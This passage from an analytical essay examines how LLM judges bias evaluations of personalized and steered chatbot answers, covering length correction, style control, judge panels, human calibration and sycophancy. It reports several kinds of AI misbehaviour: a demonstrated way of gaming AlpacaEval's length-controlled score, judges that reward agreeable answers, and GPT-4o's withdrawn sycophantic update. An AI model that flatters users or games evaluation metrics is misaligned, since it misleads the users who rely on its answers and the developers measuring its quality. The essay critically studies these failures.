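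The reward doesn't measure whether an answer is correct or clear, so the side effect q has to be measured separately. Routing lowered Qwen's accuracy by 10.5 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and by 14.1 points on BBQ, a test of social bias. These two drops seem large enough to matter to a user, although Spohn and colleagues call the losses generally small.

### Asking the judge opposite questions

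To choose their judge, the researchers asked each candidate to score the same answer twice from 1 to 10, once for how well it follows a principle and once for how well it avoids the principle. The two scores should add up to 11, so an answer that gets 8 for being elaborate should get 3 for avoiding elaboration. They measured how far the sum was from 11 on average, and whether one score fell as the other rose.

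Both measures are necessary because a judge that always gives 5 to the first question and 6 to the second has a perfect sum but doesn't distinguish between answers. Of the candidates, gpt-oss-120b offered the best trade-off. Two Qwen models did similarly well but were slower.

The sum shows when a judge tends to agree with whatever it is asked. If it scores an answer 8 for being elaborate and 7 for avoiding elaboration, the sum is 15. Language models have a similar problem when they fill in personality questionnaires. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared 56 models' scores on items worded in favour of a trait with their scores on items worded against it. It concludes that the models' apparent consistency came mainly from response bias rather than stable traits. The result was nearly unchanged on items without negation,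 so difficulty with words like "not" didn't explain it.

However, the check can't detect a judge that is consistently wrong. For example, if a long answer deserves 7 for being elaborate and 4 for avoiding elaboration, a judge that overrates length could give it 9 and 2, which also add up to 11.

The numbers on the scale can also influence a judge. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) kept the question the same but reversed the scale, so that 1 meant excellent. One of the seven judges tested, gpt-oss-120b, gave exactly the same score 69.9% of the time when it scored MT-Bench conversations twice on the usual ten-point scale. When one of the two scales was reversed and the scores converted back, agreement fell to 57.5%, a drop of about 12 points beyond the judge's ordinary inconsistency.

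Averaging the scores from both scales raised the judge's accuracy on another benchmark from 85.2% to 88.5%, though some of this gain could come from having two scores instead of one. These tests measured quality, so the effect on style scores may differ. An evaluator could do the same with opposite questions by averaging the first score with 11 minus the second. This would cancel a tendency to agree, but would not correct a judge that consistently overrates length.

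### Ten draws and a lopsided judge

The benchmark's guarantee holds on average over all mappings. Ten attributes and ten principles allow about 3.7 billion mappings, and Spohn and colleagues drew ten. In any one mapping, a system that ignores its users can score well by chance. If a model naturally writes more in reply to verbose prompts, its score rises when verbose users want elaborate answers and falls when they want terse ones. The spread of 0.08 for unpersonalized Qwen suggests that this effect was modest, but retrieval beat that baseline by only 0.13, so a single mapping could easily have hidden or exaggerated retrieval's benefit.

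A bigger limitation is that the guarantee protects only the zero point. It ensures that a system that ignores its users doesn't appear personalized, but the size of a personalized system's gain still depends on the judge. Consider a perfect system that gives answer y₊ to users who want more of a trait and y₋ to an equal number who want less. Its average gain over the usual answer is

gain = (J(y₊) − J(y₋)) / 2

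In the two-user example, the gain is (9 − 5) / 2 = 2. Suppose the judge is less sensitive to brevity and gives the short answer 6 instead of 5. The gain falls to 1.5, although the answers are the same. A system that ignores its users would still average zero, so the baseline would not reveal the problem. The judge could also reverse the ranking of two systems if one was better at lengthening answers and the other at shortening them.

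*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment, shows how much a judge's scoring habits can distort measured effects. It calculates each effect by subtracting the control score from the treatment score. One of its two judges rarely gave a score of 0, so its control scores averaged 1.207, compared with 0.289 for the other judge. Its scores also produced eight negative effects among 24 comparisons, compared with one for the other judge. The two judges still ranked the chatbots almost identically (correlation 0.98), so the researchers rely on the ranking and treat the effect sizes as specific to their main judge.

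APM provides weak evidence of a similar imbalance. Spohn and colleagues normally label the training users by comparing the judge's scores for an answer that follows a principle and one that avoids it. They also tried using only the first answer and measuring how far its score is from the midpoint of 5.5, which works only if the judge's scores are symmetric around the midpoint. With this method, routing's average gain on Qwen fell from 1.11 points to 0.49. The method also has half as many answers to learn from, so asymmetry may not be the only cause.

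Even a perfect judge would find uneven gains, because ordinary answers don't start in the middle of the scale. In the collection the researchers used to choose their principles, answers averaged 2.22 for acknowledging uncertainty on a scale of 1 to 10. A system can lower that average by at most 1.22 points for users who want less acknowledgement, but can raise it by up to 7.78 for those who want more. Reporting each direction separately for each principle would show whether a system serves both kinds of user, which an overall win rate can't show.

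### Invented users and random wishes

All the users and their histories are synthetic, and gpt-oss-120b both rewrote the prompts and judged the answers. Some of the clues to users' traits in the rewritten prompts are implausibly strong. "Nervous about" is more than 6,000 times as common in the anxious users' prompts as in the comparison prompts. The most distinctive phrase among users who avoid sounding anxious, "clear step", is only about six times as common as elsewhere. Routing may therefore recognise anxious users almost perfectly but the other group hardly at all.

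Stable facts about users are harder to extract from real conversations than from synthetic ones. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model do this, human annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the facts from real conversations. A common mistake was to infer too much from one request, such as deciding that someone was learning French because they had asked for a translation.

Simulated users also write differently from people. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, had GPT-4o and 30 people edit summaries for a particular audience while a system tried to learn their preferences from the edits. For an audience of children, GPT-4o's edited summaries averaged 157 tokens and the people's averaged 88. Both learning methods beat the baseline after a single edit by GPT-4o. With people, only one method improved over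 time, and the participants in that group seemed mostly to be deleting sentences. The human groups had only 8 to 13 people each, but the result is a reason to doubt that a method that works with simulated users will also work with people.

APM also gives each user a fixed preference, whatever they ask about. *EXACT* (2026) reports that in existing human preference datasets, the same person often prefers different styles for different prompts. Someone might want a single line about a houseplant and a careful explanation of a medical result. A system that learned one preference per user could do well on APM but get the style of one of those answers wrong.

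APM assigns wishes to users at random, which is its most important difference from real life. It therefore tests whether a system can infer an arbitrary rule and apply it to a new person. It can't measure how satisfied a real population would be, because real wishes are neither balanced nor arbitrary. Training a model on everyone's pooled preferences can't help on average in APM, because the wishes cancel out.

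In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier, and had them compare models without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, a model trained on the pooled ratings of all participants in the original study scored 4.33 points higher than the untuned model. A model that also learned about each individual scored 5.78 points higher than the untuned model. About three-quarters of that gain therefore didn't require tailoring answers to individuals.

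A developer could make APM more realistic by making each wish as common as it is among real users, but the guarantee would no longer hold. If 70% of users wanted long answers, a system that sent long answers to everyone would win about 70% of comparisons on that trait. It would deserve those wins, because most users would get what they wanted, but the win rate would no longer be evidence that the system could tell its users apart.

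## Adjusting scores for length and style after the fact

Once the verdicts on the steered answers exist, it is too late to randomize users' wishes, and a developer can only correct the verdicts. The usual correction is a regression that estimates how much of each win came from length or formatting, then subtracts that part. This can work well when nobody was trying to change length or formatting, but when either is the target of steering, the correction mostly subtracts the effect the developer wanted to measure.

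### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own, and developers could raise their models' win rates just by making them wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression with three terms to the judge's verdicts:

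log-odds that the model wins = model + length + instruction

- *Model* is a constant for how much the judge prefers this model's answers to the baseline's, apart from the other two terms.
- *Length* is φ × tanh(L / s). L is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the strength of the effect. The function tanh flattens out, so a gap of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two as 0.96 and three as 0.995.
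- *Instruction* allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others.

To get the corrected win rate, they set L to zero, which removes the length term. They then calculated the chance of winning on each instruction from the other two terms and averaged the results.

The correction changed the rankings a good deal. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers a little more than half as long as the baseline's. Its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and it moved up 20 places. Several open models that wrote longer answers than the baseline fell eight places. Across 38 models, the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking by human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

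The length correction created a new way to inflate scores. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The correction then attributed nearly all the losses to short length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

### Style control in public rankings

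Chatbot Arena uses votes from people who compare two anonymous answers to their own question. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the research group that then ran the site added four features to its Bradley–Terry model: length, headers, bold text and lists. Each feature is the difference between the answers divided by their sum,

(A − B) / (A + B)

which the group then normalized. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens the ratio is 0.02, and for answers of 40 and 20 it is 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times.

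Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If normalizing means dividing by the standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer would beat an otherwise equal answer about 56% of the time. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for the longer answers that contain them. Controlling for all four features dropped Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

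The length-controlled AlpacaEval is now mostly of historical interest, but public rankings still use this kind of regression. Arena (formerly LMArena) tried adding emoji and emotional tone to its regression in April 2025. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the style coefficients were fairly stable from April to July of that year. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes the company's current ranking software, which includes the extra terms for style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that corrects for length, formatting and loading time.

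Arena has also changed what it corrects for. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it stopped applying style control by default to its search ranking in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 it added two corrections unrelated to style, one for the answer shown on the left and one for models made by the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

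### When length is the target

In what amounts to a steering experiment, Dubois and colleagues also told models to answer "with as much detail as possible" or as concisely as possible, and compared the results with GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers.

| Model | Win rate, concise (raw → corrected) | Win rate, ordinary (raw → corrected) | Win rate, detailed (raw → corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
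| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the instruction to give more detail raised the win rate to 64.3%, or 0.59 in log-odds. Correcting for length reduced it to 51.6%, or 0.06, removing about nine-tenths of the effect. This is what the correction is meant to do when ranking models, but for a developer who steered toward length on purpose, it removes most of the effect they want to measure. The 51.6% estimates how often the judge would have preferred the detailed answers if they had been no longer than the ordinary ones. It doesn't show whether steering made the answers longer or whether anyone was better off.

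The earlier formula makes the loss explicit. With steering toward length, the log-odds are b + m + q for a user who wants long answers and b − m + q for one who wants short answers. Removing the length difference removes b and m together and leaves only q. Take b = 0.8 and m = 0.2 again, but suppose steering makes the answers somewhat less coherent, so that q = −0.2:

| | Raw win rate | Corrected for length |
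|---|---|---|
| User wants long answers | 69% | 45% |
| User wants short answers | 60% | 45% |

The corrected score is the same whether or not steering served the user. It is still useful, because a score of 45% is a sign that quality fell. A developer could report it as a measure of side effects, alongside a word count.

The correction keeps the matching effect in one design. Suppose the judge sees each user's profile, and the system lengthens or shortens answers according to what each user wants. With no side effects, the log-odds in the matched cells are 1.0 for lengthened answers and −0.6 for shortened ones. A line through these points has a slope of 0.8, which is b, and passes through 0.2 at equal length, which is m + q. The corrected win rate is then 55%, which is the correct value.

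This regression works fairly well even when steering is lopsided. In the earlier example, where steering lengthened answers only half as much as it shortened them, the plain average of the matched cells was −0.05, which made personalization look harmful. A regression on the measured length gives 0.13, close to the correct 0.15. But the regression can't separate m from q, and it needs steering in both directions. If every steered answer is longer, there are few or no pairs of equal length to estimate from.

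A correction based on human votes can remove the matching effect too. The voters in Chatbot Arena wrote the questions, so their preference for longer answers partly reflects what they wanted from those answers. For tone, Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat them 54% of the time. The company suspects the negative answers won because some users make requests like "Roast me". A model that did as they asked deserved those wins, and a correction for tone would take some of them away.

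Another approach is to state the desired length and check whether the model complies. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues for this because the right length for many questions is unclear. It also found that changing the length instructions still moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. When length is the target, checking against a stated length is a better test than either win rate, though it measures only compliance, not whether the user was happy with the result.

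### Correcting for a consequence of steering

A length correction can mislead even a developer who only wants to know whether quality held up. An answer's length depends on both the steering and how much content it has, so steered and unsteered answers of the same length may differ in content.

Suppose half of a model's unsteered answers make two useful points in 100 words and the other half make four in 200 words. Steering adds 100 words of padding to every answer and changes nothing else. The judge scores answers only on their useful points.

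| | Answers with two points | Answers with four points |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 100 words | 200 words |
| Steered | 200 words | 300 words |

Steered and unsteered answers average three points each, so the raw win rate is correctly 50%. The only answers of equal length are the steered ones with two points and the unsteered ones with four, and the judge prefers the unsteered answer every time. The correction would therefore show serious damage to quality even though steering had removed nothing. Statisticians call this *post-treatment bias*.

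Dubois and colleagues describe length as a mediator, a step through which the choice of model affects the verdict, and they want to estimate the effect that remains when length is held fixed. That is a sensible target for a ranking, but the regression estimates it correctly only if nothing else influences both length and the verdict. LMSYS acknowledges this weakness and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

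Scale AI's correction for loading time may remove some real differences in quality. Voters favoured slower answers, all else being equal. The company suggests that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but accepts that a factor missing from the regression could explain the result. Models that reason before answering take longer to load, so if reasoning makes their answers better, the correction wrongly attributes some of that benefit to the wait. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd place to 4th without extended reasoning and from 2nd to 7th with it. We can't tell from the data how much of the larger drop came from removing a real benefit of reasoning.

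### Steered answers outside the usual range

Chatbot Arena estimates one length coefficient for all models, mostly from unsteered answers. A developer who applies such a coefficient to steered answers has to assume that it still holds for much larger differences in length. Suppose the unsteered answers differ by up to 50 words, and each extra word adds 0.01 to the log-odds that a judge prefers the longer answer. For a steered answer that is 200 words longer, a linear correction would subtract 2.0. If the effect levels off after 100 words, the extra length added only 1.0, so the correction subtracts 1.0 too much, and an equally good answer appears to win 27% of the time instead of 50%.

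AlpacaEval's flattening function reflects an assumption that very large length differences matter little more than large ones. This is plausible, but it fails for a judge that starts to penalise padding, as Claude did in one of the tests described earlier. AlpacaEval estimates the length effect separately for each model, so a steered model's coefficient comes from its own answers. But if nearly all of those answers are longer than the baseline's, the win rate at equal length is again an extrapolation.

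Arena's search ranking shows that a coefficient may not transfer even between two kinds of ordinary answer. Steering could change the relationship between length and preference more, because it may add words of a different kind. Voters may like long answers because an answer is usually longer when there was more to say, which is no longer true when an activation vector supplies the words. A developer should at least plot the judge's verdicts against length for the steered answers themselves, and report no corrected score where the steered and unsteered answers hardly overlap in length.

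### Telling the judge to ignore style

The easiest remedy is to add a line to the judge's prompt, such as "do not let length influence your decision". Such instructions have had mixed results, as in the study of job interviews described earlier.

If the judge did ignore length, b would be zero, but so would m, and the judge couldn't give the houseplant system any credit for sending the experienced gardener a single line. It would be better to tell the judge that length matters only as much as this user cares about it. To check that this instruction worked, the developer would then have to swap the user profiles and measure b again with the new prompt.

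### Panels of judges

Many evaluators use several judges from different companies, hoping that their biases will cancel. Averaging helps with errors that differ between judges, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share. If one judge has b = 0.8 for length and another has b = −0.8, the effect of length cancels in their average log-odds. But if every judge has b = 0.8, the average does too, however many judges there are.

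Majority voting can make a shared bias worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues' prompted judges chose the more agreeable answer about 80% of the time. If three judges each did so 80% of the time and voted independently, the majority would choose that answer about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). In practice, the judges would often favour it on the same questions, so the increase would be smaller, but voting would not lower the rate to the human level of about 50%.

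When the trait is the target, a panel has the advantage of preserving the signal the developer wants, provided each judge reads the user's profile. Averaging the judges' log-odds then also averages their matching effects. For length, the developer may even be able to pick judges with opposite preferences. This is harder for confidence, since all five judges in the EMBER benchmark ranked hedged answers last.

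Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, train a correction that pulls each judge toward the panel's average. They had ten language models answer 500 prompts and judge one another's answers. Each judge's verdicts produce Elo ratings, which rise after a win and fall after a loss. A small neural network adjusts how much each verdict counts. It compares the two answers with each other and with the judge's own answer, because judges often favour text that resembles their own. The training uses no human labels.

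On 100 new prompts with human labels, the spread between the judges' ratings fell by 63%, and their average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But averaging the ten judges' original ratings gave a correlation of 0.89. The method can therefore improve a single judge but doesn't replace a panel. These correlations cover only ten models.

More agreement between judges isn't necessarily an improvement. When Zhang and colleagues removed the comparison with the judge's own answer, the judges agreed slightly more than with the full method, but their correlation with people fell to 0.51, below its starting value. The researchers also warn that if most judges like verbosity, the method may reinforce that bias.

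Their theorem has the same limit. It proves that the judges' total bias can't increase in a simplified version of the method. For three judges with biases of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, moving all of them to the average of 0.6 leaves the total at 1.8. The total falls only if some biases have opposite signs. Since none of the judges has any information about the user, a judge that correctly favoured a short answer for the gardener would look like an outlier, and the method would pull it toward the others.

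### Judges trained against known biases

Zhou and colleagues released the JudgeBiasBench test in March 2026 and also used its 12 biases to train judges. For the style biases, they kept the answer that people had preferred and had GPT-4o write additional bad answers, which contained subtle errors and strongly displayed a trait such as length, flattery or assertiveness. They then trained judges to prefer the good answer over the bad ones.

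The table shows test results averaged over all the biases that apply to each type of judge. The "overturned" column gives the share of correct verdicts that the added bias made wrong.

| Judge and training | Correct on original pairs | Correct with bias added | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted, no extra training | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted, trained without the biased examples | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
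| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted, trained with them | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model, ordinary training | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model, trained with biased examples | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% |

Zhou and colleagues present the low figures in the last column as a gain in robustness. The change is large, but both judges trained on biased examples became *more* accurate when the researchers added a bias. A judge indifferent to the added trait should do about equally well on both sets of pairs. In the training examples and the style tests, the trait is always in the worse answer, so a judge can do well by learning to treat it as a sign of a bad answer.

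Other explanations are possible. Practice with subtly wrong answers may have made the judges better at finding errors, and the averages include biases unrelated to style. But if the judges did learn to penalise the traits, they are unsuitable for scoring steered answers. A judge with b = −0.5 for length would give an equally good but longer answer a 38% chance of winning, so successful steering would look like a failure. Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining, which also added the trait only to rejected answers, carries the same risk.

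A simple check is to add the trait to the better answer and see whether the judge's accuracy falls. The training data could include the trait in the better answer half of the time, so that the trait no longer predicts which answer is worse. But a judge trained this way on length would learn that length is irrelevant, which is wrong for a user who cares about it. The training examples would also need user profiles, with the long answer correct for some users and the short one for others.

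### Calibrating the judge on human verdicts

When the trait being adjusted for is also the steering target, the remedy that works best is to collect a small number of human verdicts on the steered answers and use them to correct the judge. This removes the difference between the judge's choices and people's choices, rather than the whole effect of length, so if users did prefer the longer answers, that preference stays in the result.

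One version is the *prediction-powered estimator*. The developer has the judge score a large set of comparisons, and has both the judge and the users score a small random sample from the same source. Then

estimated win rate = judge on large set + (users on small set − judge on small set)

Suppose the judge picks the steered answer in 69% of 2,000 comparisons. In another 200, it picks the steered answer 140 times (70%) and the users pick it 104 times (52%). The estimate is

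69% + (52% − 70%) = 51%

The judge's bias toward the trait accounted for almost all of the apparently clear success. The formula cancels this bias on average, whatever its size or cause.

The developer could also ignore the judge's verdicts and report the users' 52%. Whether the judge adds anything depends on how often it agrees with the users about individual comparisons. If they disagree on 40 of the 200, with the judge choosing the steered answer in 38 of these and the users choosing it in two, the estimate that uses both sets of verdicts has a 95% margin of error of about 6.0 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for the users' verdicts alone. Adding the judge's 2,000 verdicts therefore improves precision about as much as adding 64 human ones.

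A judge that disagrees with the users more often can widen the margin. If it disagreed on 68 of the 200 comparisons and had the same overall bias, the margin would be 8.0 points, wider than with no judge. Puech and colleagues' profile-aware judge disagreed with the researchers on about 26% of comparisons. At that rate, the judge here would not narrow the margin even if it had no bias. A refinement of the method multiplies both of the judge's figures by a weight chosen from the data, which shrinks toward zero when the judge is uninformative.

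The human verdicts have to come from the users themselves, such as the gardener. Other people have their own taste in length, and calibrating to their verdicts would replace the judge's preference with theirs. It also helps to calculate the correction separately for users who want more of the trait and users who want less. A judge that favours length overrates the steered answers for the first group and underrates those for the second, so the two errors can cancel in the overall figure even when both groups' results are badly wrong.

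The sample must also consist of steered answers. If the developer estimated the correction on ordinary answers, where the judge was perhaps only 5 points too generous to the longer answer, the corrected win rate would be 64% instead of 51%. Each new steering strength or version of the judge also needs its own sample. At 200 human verdicts per sample, comparing ten strengths would take 2,000, so it makes sense to narrow the choice first with word counts and coherence scores.

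## What claims of personalized alignment can rest on

A developer who claims that a model is aligned with each of its users may mean that its answers changed as intended, met each user's stated wish, or left the user better off. Most published evaluations address only the first two. According to *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), they rely heavily on rule-based metrics or on language-model judges that work from a persona. Such evidence may be enough to infer that users benefit from a change in length, because someone who asks for short answers and gets them is probably happier, but it is much less reliable for flattery, because people can enjoy agreement that harms them.

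### Personalized Soups

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained a separate version of a small model for each of six preferences. The preferences form three opposed pairs: answers for a schoolchild or a PhD student, concise or informative answers, and friendly or unfriendly answers. For a user who wanted, say, simple, concise and friendly answers, they averaged the weights of the three matching versions. Choosing one preference from each pair gives eight possible kinds of user.

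Each personalized answer was compared with the base model's answer, which was the same for every user. GPT-4 judged the two answers on one preference at a time, for example by choosing the one that was more "concise and to the point". The answer that won on more preferences than it lost on won the comparison. Twenty-four crowdworkers judged a smaller set in the same way. Excluding ties, the personalized answers won 60% of GPT-4's comparisons and 61% of the crowdworkers'.

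These averages could hide a judge that likes long answers, but the paper also gives the counts for each kind of user. Adding them up for each preference gives the following win rates:

| Users who wanted | GPT-4 as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Concise answers | 60% | 54% |
| Informative answers | 60% | 67% |
| Friendly answers | 61% | 67% |
| Unfriendly answers | 58% | 55% |
| Answers for a schoolchild | 66% | 70% |
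| Answers for a PhD student | 53% | 52% |

GPT-4's results show no sign of a preference for length. In the earlier formula, the 60% for each group implies that b is close to zero and m + q is about 0.4. The crowdworkers' gap between concise and informative answers could be chance, since it rests on only 172 decided comparisons. The most consistent gap is in the last two rows, where the method clearly helped users who wanted simple answers but may not have helped those who wanted expert ones at all. This may be because a model with 7 billion parameters can't write for a PhD student.

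The design supports the claim that the personalized answers fitted the whole set of stated wishes better than answers that ignored them. The table doesn't show that the answers meant to be concise were concise, which a word count would settle. Concision was one of three votes, so for a user who wanted it, an answer could win by being simpler and friendlier without being shorter.

General quality doesn't seem to explain the wins either. When GPT-4 judged the overall quality of the answers, with no preference specified, Personalized Soups did about as well as the base model. This suggests that q is small, at least as measured by GPT-4.

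GPT-4 had also labelled the training data, so the models may have learned GPT-4's idea of a friendly or concise answer. The crowdworkers' 61% makes it unlikely that this explains the whole gain, but the choice of judge affected closer comparisons. GPT-4 preferred Personalized Soups to a rival method that trains one model on all eight combinations, giving it a win rate of 53%, but people preferred the rival and gave Personalized Soups a win rate of 44%.

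### Amulet and the two ends of length

Later methods often reuse this setup. *Persona-judge* (2025), for example, takes its test questions from Personalized Soups and uses a GPT judge for some of its win rates. *Amulet* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports verbose and concise answers separately, which makes its results easier to interpret.

Amulet needs no training. As the model writes, Amulet compares the probability of each possible next word with and without an instruction such as "be concise", and exaggerates the difference. The evaluation relied mainly on a reward model, ArmoRM-8B, to score how well each answer followed instructions. The table gives average scores over four sets of questions.

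| Model | Verbose answers wanted (unsteered → Amulet) | Concise answers wanted (unsteered → Amulet) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.30 → 0.31 | 0.43 → 0.51 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.31 → 0.30 | 0.41 → 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.30 → 0.44 | 0.38 → 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.28 → 0.32 | 0.36 → 0.50 |

The data can't show that the reward model inflated the results for concision by favouring short answers. Chatbots tend to write at length, so Amulet may have been able to shorten answers more than it could lengthen them. The two columns may also not share a scale, because the unsteered model wasn't given the preference, yet its answers got higher scores when they were scored for concision.

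GPT-4o, the second judge, favoured Amulet more strongly for verbose answers than for concise ones, the reverse of the first judge's order. Even for concise answers, Amulet won 61.7% of comparisons with the strongest rival method. By both judges' ratings, then, Amulet usually helped with both preferences, but the ratings differ on which it helped more. This pattern would arise if one judge favoured longer answers and the other shorter ones, but several other differences between the judges would also produce it.

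A swap test, which scores the same answers with the stated preference reversed, would be an easy way to check whether either judge's bias affected the results. Without one, the fairest reading is that Amulet met the stated preference according to two judges that were given that preference. I see no grounds in the results for discounting that finding or for treating it as evidence that users were happier.

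*Spectral Souping* (2026) avoids some of this uncertainty by inventing users whose preferences are known exactly. Each user has four weights, one for each of four features of an answer, and prefers the answer with the highest weighted sum. Researchers can therefore check whether a method recovers a user's ranking, but not whether real people's preferences work like a weighted sum. The randomized wishes in APM have the same limit.

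### Do people prefer agreement?

One of Amulet's eight target preferences is "sycophantic". Personalization researchers can thus count sycophancy as a success, although safety researchers count it as a fault. Whether a judge's preference for agreement is a bias depends partly on whether users share that preference.

Sharma and colleagues suggested in 2023 that chatbots become sycophantic because people reward validating answers in preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three large datasets of human choices. A language model rated how much each answer agreed with the user, and the researchers checked whether people had chosen the one that agreed more.

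| Collection | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. These preferences are mild, and some are sensible, since a good answer should agree with a user who is right. People had also split about evenly when they chose between the answers in counterfactual pairs, while prompted judges chose agreement far more often.

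Chatbot Arena voters preferred agreeable answers even when the user made a moral or interpersonal claim that the researchers' grader considered invalid. They chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, while Community Alignment participants chose the less agreeable answer 2.3 points more often. Arena voters were judging answers to their own questions, so they may have been defending their own behaviour. But the collections also differ in their questions and instructions, and none of them compares answers that differ only in how agreeable they are.

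Experiments can separate agreement from other qualities. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with sycophantic or less sycophantic models. Participants rated the sycophantic answers more highly, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic answers also left them more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) cites this work and a study by Eder and colleagues in which users reported more trust in models that shared their opinions.

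### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew for being too sycophantic, shows how user approval can mislead a developer. OpenAI said the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

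Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the launch. It later wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this account how much of the problem came from the thumbs ratings. But it shows that a model can do well in a user trial and still be withdrawn by its developer within days. If OpenAI had added a language-model judge that gave higher scores for agreement, it would probably have been more confident in the same mistake.

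### Is a shared liking a bias?

A judge's preference for agreeable answers is arguably not a flaw. If users prefer the agreeable answer after reading both, a judge that also prefers it has predicted their choice correctly. A developer who then corrects the judge replaces the users' taste with the developer's own, which personalized alignment was supposed to prevent. Some people want encouragement more than criticism, and they may know what is good for them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, accept that adapting to a user's emotional state may be desirable in a companion or in mental-health support, although their benchmark counts it as a cost when the question is factual.

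The opposing argument is that people usually ask a question because they want more than a pleasant answer. Suppose the houseplant's owner writes, "I'm sure it doesn't need a bigger pot." She may enjoy being told she is right, give the answer a thumbs-up, and then watch the plant decline. Her rating was honest, but she gave it before she could see that the answer was bad by her own standards.

I find this second argument convincing when agreeing with the user changes the advice. It doesn't require the developer to know better than the user what she should want. She wants a healthy plant, and an immediate rating is a poor measure of whether she will get one. The argument is much weaker when the chatbot compliments her sharp eye and then gives correct advice. If she likes the compliment and it does no harm, calling her preference a bias seems patronizing. Regular praise is harder to judge, because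 it might make someone rely too much on a chatbot even if each answer is accurate.

Other people's interests matter as well. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a motorcycle club's president who believes that special motorcycle oil is a marketing gimmick. He asks a model for a section on oil changes for new members. He doesn't mention his belief, but the model has it stored in memory and recommends ordinary car oil for all types of bikes, which can make the clutch slip. The president would probably be pleased, but the guide is for the new members, who didn't ask for it to match his opinions.

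If nearly all users like agreement, swapping one user's profile for another's won't change which answer suits the user better, and the matching effect will be close to zero. The developer could then claim to have found a popular default, but to claim *personalized* alignment, they would have to show that the model also gives blunt answers to the people who want them.

### Adapting style and adapting facts

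PersistBench tests what models do with stored memories about a user. Its instructions to the judge allow a model to adapt "style, format, or tone", such as writing code in Python because the user likes it, but count adapting "facts, morals, or truth" as sycophancy. This distinction is useful for evaluating steering because it lets a developer give the user's taste full weight in matters of style, format and tone, and none in matters of fact or morality.

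The three traits can't all be classified as purely style or purely content. Length is mostly style, but it affects content when a short answer leaves out a warning. A compliment is also style, but agreeing with a false claim changes what the answer says. Confidence is the hardest to classify, because "probably" affects both how an answer sounds and what it claims. For example, if roots at the drainage holes often, but not always, mean that the pot is too small, an answer to a user who dislikes hedging can be shorter, but it should not present that explanation as certain.

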